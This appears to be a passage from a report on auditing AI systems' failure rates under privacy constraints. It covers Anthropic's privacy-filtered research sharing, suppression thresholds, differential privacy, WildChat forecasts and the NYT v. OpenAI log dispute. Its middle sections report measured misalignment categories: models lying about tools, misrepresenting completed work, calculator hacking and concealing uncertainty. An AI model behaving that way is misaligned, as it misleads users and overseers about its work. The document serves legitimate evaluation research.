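Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations in the Claude app, and METR from about 250,000 in Claude Code. The conversations came from April and May 2026, and METR's sample covered the weeks before and after a model release so that it could compare the two periods. Claude answered set questions about each conversation and grouped similar answers into clusters, and the system dropped any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The partners received only descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves.

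Anthropic's staff then read every remaining cluster description. They redacted or removed clusters containing 4.28% of conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. The Oxford figure excludes one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely because its wording had probably misled Claude. The staff shared most results about misuse with the partners but withheld descriptions of how users had got around Claude's safeguards. They gave a brief reason for each omission, so the partners could tell what was missing. Each share is well above a 1% threshold, and the missing conversations were not randomly selected.

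Minimum cluster sizes hinder an audit of rare failures more than research into common uses. Suppose a system hides every count below 10. The six strata of the invented product had 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 failures, so all six counts would be hidden. An outsider would see only the total of 21 failures in 3,000 transcripts and could not weight the failures by stratum. The unweighted rate, 0.70%, is misleading. If the minimum were 5, the only visible stratum count would be the 9 failures in the worst stratum, which would make the agent look far worse than it is.

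A hidden count still provides some evidence. Suppose a sample contains 500 unattended-sensitive sessions and the system hides the number of failures because it is below 20. The sample failure rate is then between 0% and 3.8%. In the worst case, with 19 failures, the upper bound is 5.5%. The auditor can rule out a very high failure rate but can't tell whether the agent meets a 1% threshold.

Readers can sometimes recover a hidden count by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, the published results for a cluster of 100 conversations list 70% as low frustration and 29% as medium, so the remaining conversation must be high. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it helps someone learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation. Statistical agencies are often stricter and hide a second figure to prevent the subtraction, which would leave an auditor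 without the count for another stratum.

To test the protections, Anthropic gave the published clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more on request. They failed to identify any user or break any of Anthropic's privacy rules. However, they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated wording peculiar to that software. Two weeks' work by one team is encouraging but limited evidence.

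Anthropic's main response is to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This makes sense for privacy, but it limits the data available on groups that are already statistically weak. If 12 companies account for all the sessions in a stratum, a minimum of 50 accounts would hide that stratum even if it contained 100,000 sessions.

Regular monitoring would raise a further privacy problem if it followed the same users over time. Anthropic believes an attacker would gain little by combining its studies, because each uses a new random sample from a different period, but it would reconsider this if it supported research that tracked the same users. An auditor would need that kind of research to learn whether the same customers' agents improved between June and July.

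### Adding noise to small counts

*Differential privacy* replaces the minimum size with random noise. It guarantees that adding or removing one account changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number chosen in advance. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The standard method for counts adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is:

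scale = most failures that one account can add to the count / ε

With ε = 1 and at most one sampled session per account, the noise has scale 1 and falls between −3 and 3 about 95% of the time. If one account can contribute ten sessions, the scale is 10 and the 95% range is −30 to 30. Lowering ε to 0.1 with one session per account has the same effect.

A small stratum will often contain 0 to 3 failures. The table shows how often the published count would be below 1.5, which would lead a reader to guess 0 or 1.

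| True failures in the sample | Noise scale 1 | Noise scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 57% |
| 1 | 70% | 52% |
| 2 | 30% | 48% |
| 3 | 11% | 43% |

The published count helps to identify which of these four numbers is the true one if the scale is 1, but is almost useless if the scale is 10. Even at a scale of 1, the upper bound has to allow for the noise. Suppose the published count for 302 transcripts is 0, and the auditor reserves half of the 5% error for the noise and half for sampling error. The true count could then be as high as 2, and the exact bound for 2 failures in 302 transcripts is about 2.4%, compared with 0.99% for a count known to be 0. At a scale of 10, the true count could be as high as 29, and the bound would be 13.5%.

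The noise that differential privacy adds has little effect on large counts. When a judge flags 6,790 of a million sessions, an error of 3 or even 30 makes no practical difference. Differential privacy therefore works well for publishing the overall rate but poorly for results from the smallest strata.

For those strata, someone with access to the exact counts, such as an outside auditor working on the developer's servers, should calculate the bounds before anyone adds noise or suppresses counts. The auditor can then publish only whether the stratum was shown below, shown above or undetermined, along with the number of transcripts read. This reveals less than the count does, though in a stratum with very few customers it may still reveal something about one of them.

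### Public chats as a substitute

Researchers with no access to a developer's traffic can use public conversations. The best-known collection is WildChat, with a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT, running on the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat conversations could replace production data in their forecasts. They took 100,000 at random, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the resulting failure rates with the real ones. The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time.

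An average error of a factor of 2.44 is too large for a decision near a threshold, since a forecast of 0.5% would typically mean a true rate of about 0.2% or 1.2%. Individual errors can be much larger. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that, in a companion analysis with five models, 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. If that range also held for a new product, a forecast would have to be below about 0.09% to support a claim that the true rate is under 1%.

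This result would probably not hold for agents. Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, as in the other categories they tracked. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. The production rates in the comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much rarer than in Codex, so a test against real agent traffic might well show larger errors.

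Calculator hacking was the one agent category with a good result. WildChat conversations triggered it in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as real use did, although no model had shown that behaviour when people wrote the original chats. Old conversations can evidently trigger a new failure if it needs only an ordinary question and a tool.

Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without the reasoning, a difference that chance could explain. But in the companion analysis, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

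WildChat may be more useful for comparing developers. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 of its prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the answers. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that searches for misbehaviour in invented scenarios, the two rankings were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why, and suggest that both methods may partly measure general quality. A ranking doesn't show whether any model meets a threshold. WildChat also contains no unattended sessions on sensitive systems.

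### The dispute over 20 million ChatGPT logs

Courts can force a developer to hand over real transcripts. The largest such case began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. Other publishers joined, and the plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, which is effectively a failure rate.

The publishers asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal information removed. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only some of the conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein found Wang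 had adequately weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance. She had pointed to the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing court order protecting confidential material.

The smaller sample loses little precision for common behaviours. If 1% of conversations showed some behaviour, a random sample of 20 million would measure that share to within about 0.004 percentage points. The larger sample would matter only for very rare events. An event that happens once in 10 million conversations would appear about twice in 20 million and 12 times in 120 million.

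Redaction damaged the sample far more than the reduction in size did. The logs OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions made by an automated tool, which Wang put at over a thousand per conversation. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*, report that she told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less. According to News Plaintiffs, she called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version a week later.

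Redaction could hide failures in an audit of agents. A reviewer can't tell whether an agent used a password without permission if the redaction tool has blacked out the password, the name of the server and the user's instructions. Before redacting a whole sample, a developer could have reviewers label a few hundred transcripts in both original and redacted form. The share of failures that they find only in the originals shows how much the redaction hides.

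The dispute over deleted logs is unresolved. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs that it would otherwise delete. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept deleting them, including over a million conversations already chosen for the sample, which it replaced with others. They say it replaced another 731,402 conversations after a processing error. They argue that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up material online, the kind most likely to contain their articles.

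An OpenAI spokesperson called the accusations "blatantly false" and accused the publishers of invading users' privacy (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026). In August the company argued in court that it had neither violated the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search the logs (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). A ruling on whether the case can be decided without a trial will come no earlier than 2027, according to The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* (2026).

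If the publishers' figures are right, OpenAI replaced at least 1.7 million of the 20 million conversations, or almost 9%. Suppose 1% of the remaining original conversations reproduced an article. Without any assumption about the replaced ones, the share in the original sample could be anywhere from 0.9% to 9.6%, a range about a thousand times as wide as the range from sampling error. The upper end would require every replaced conversation to have reproduced an article, which is unlikely, but additional logs could not show how many did. A developer and an auditor who agree on a sample should therefore copy the chosen transcripts to separate storage on the day they draw them, and keep a list of any that later disappear.
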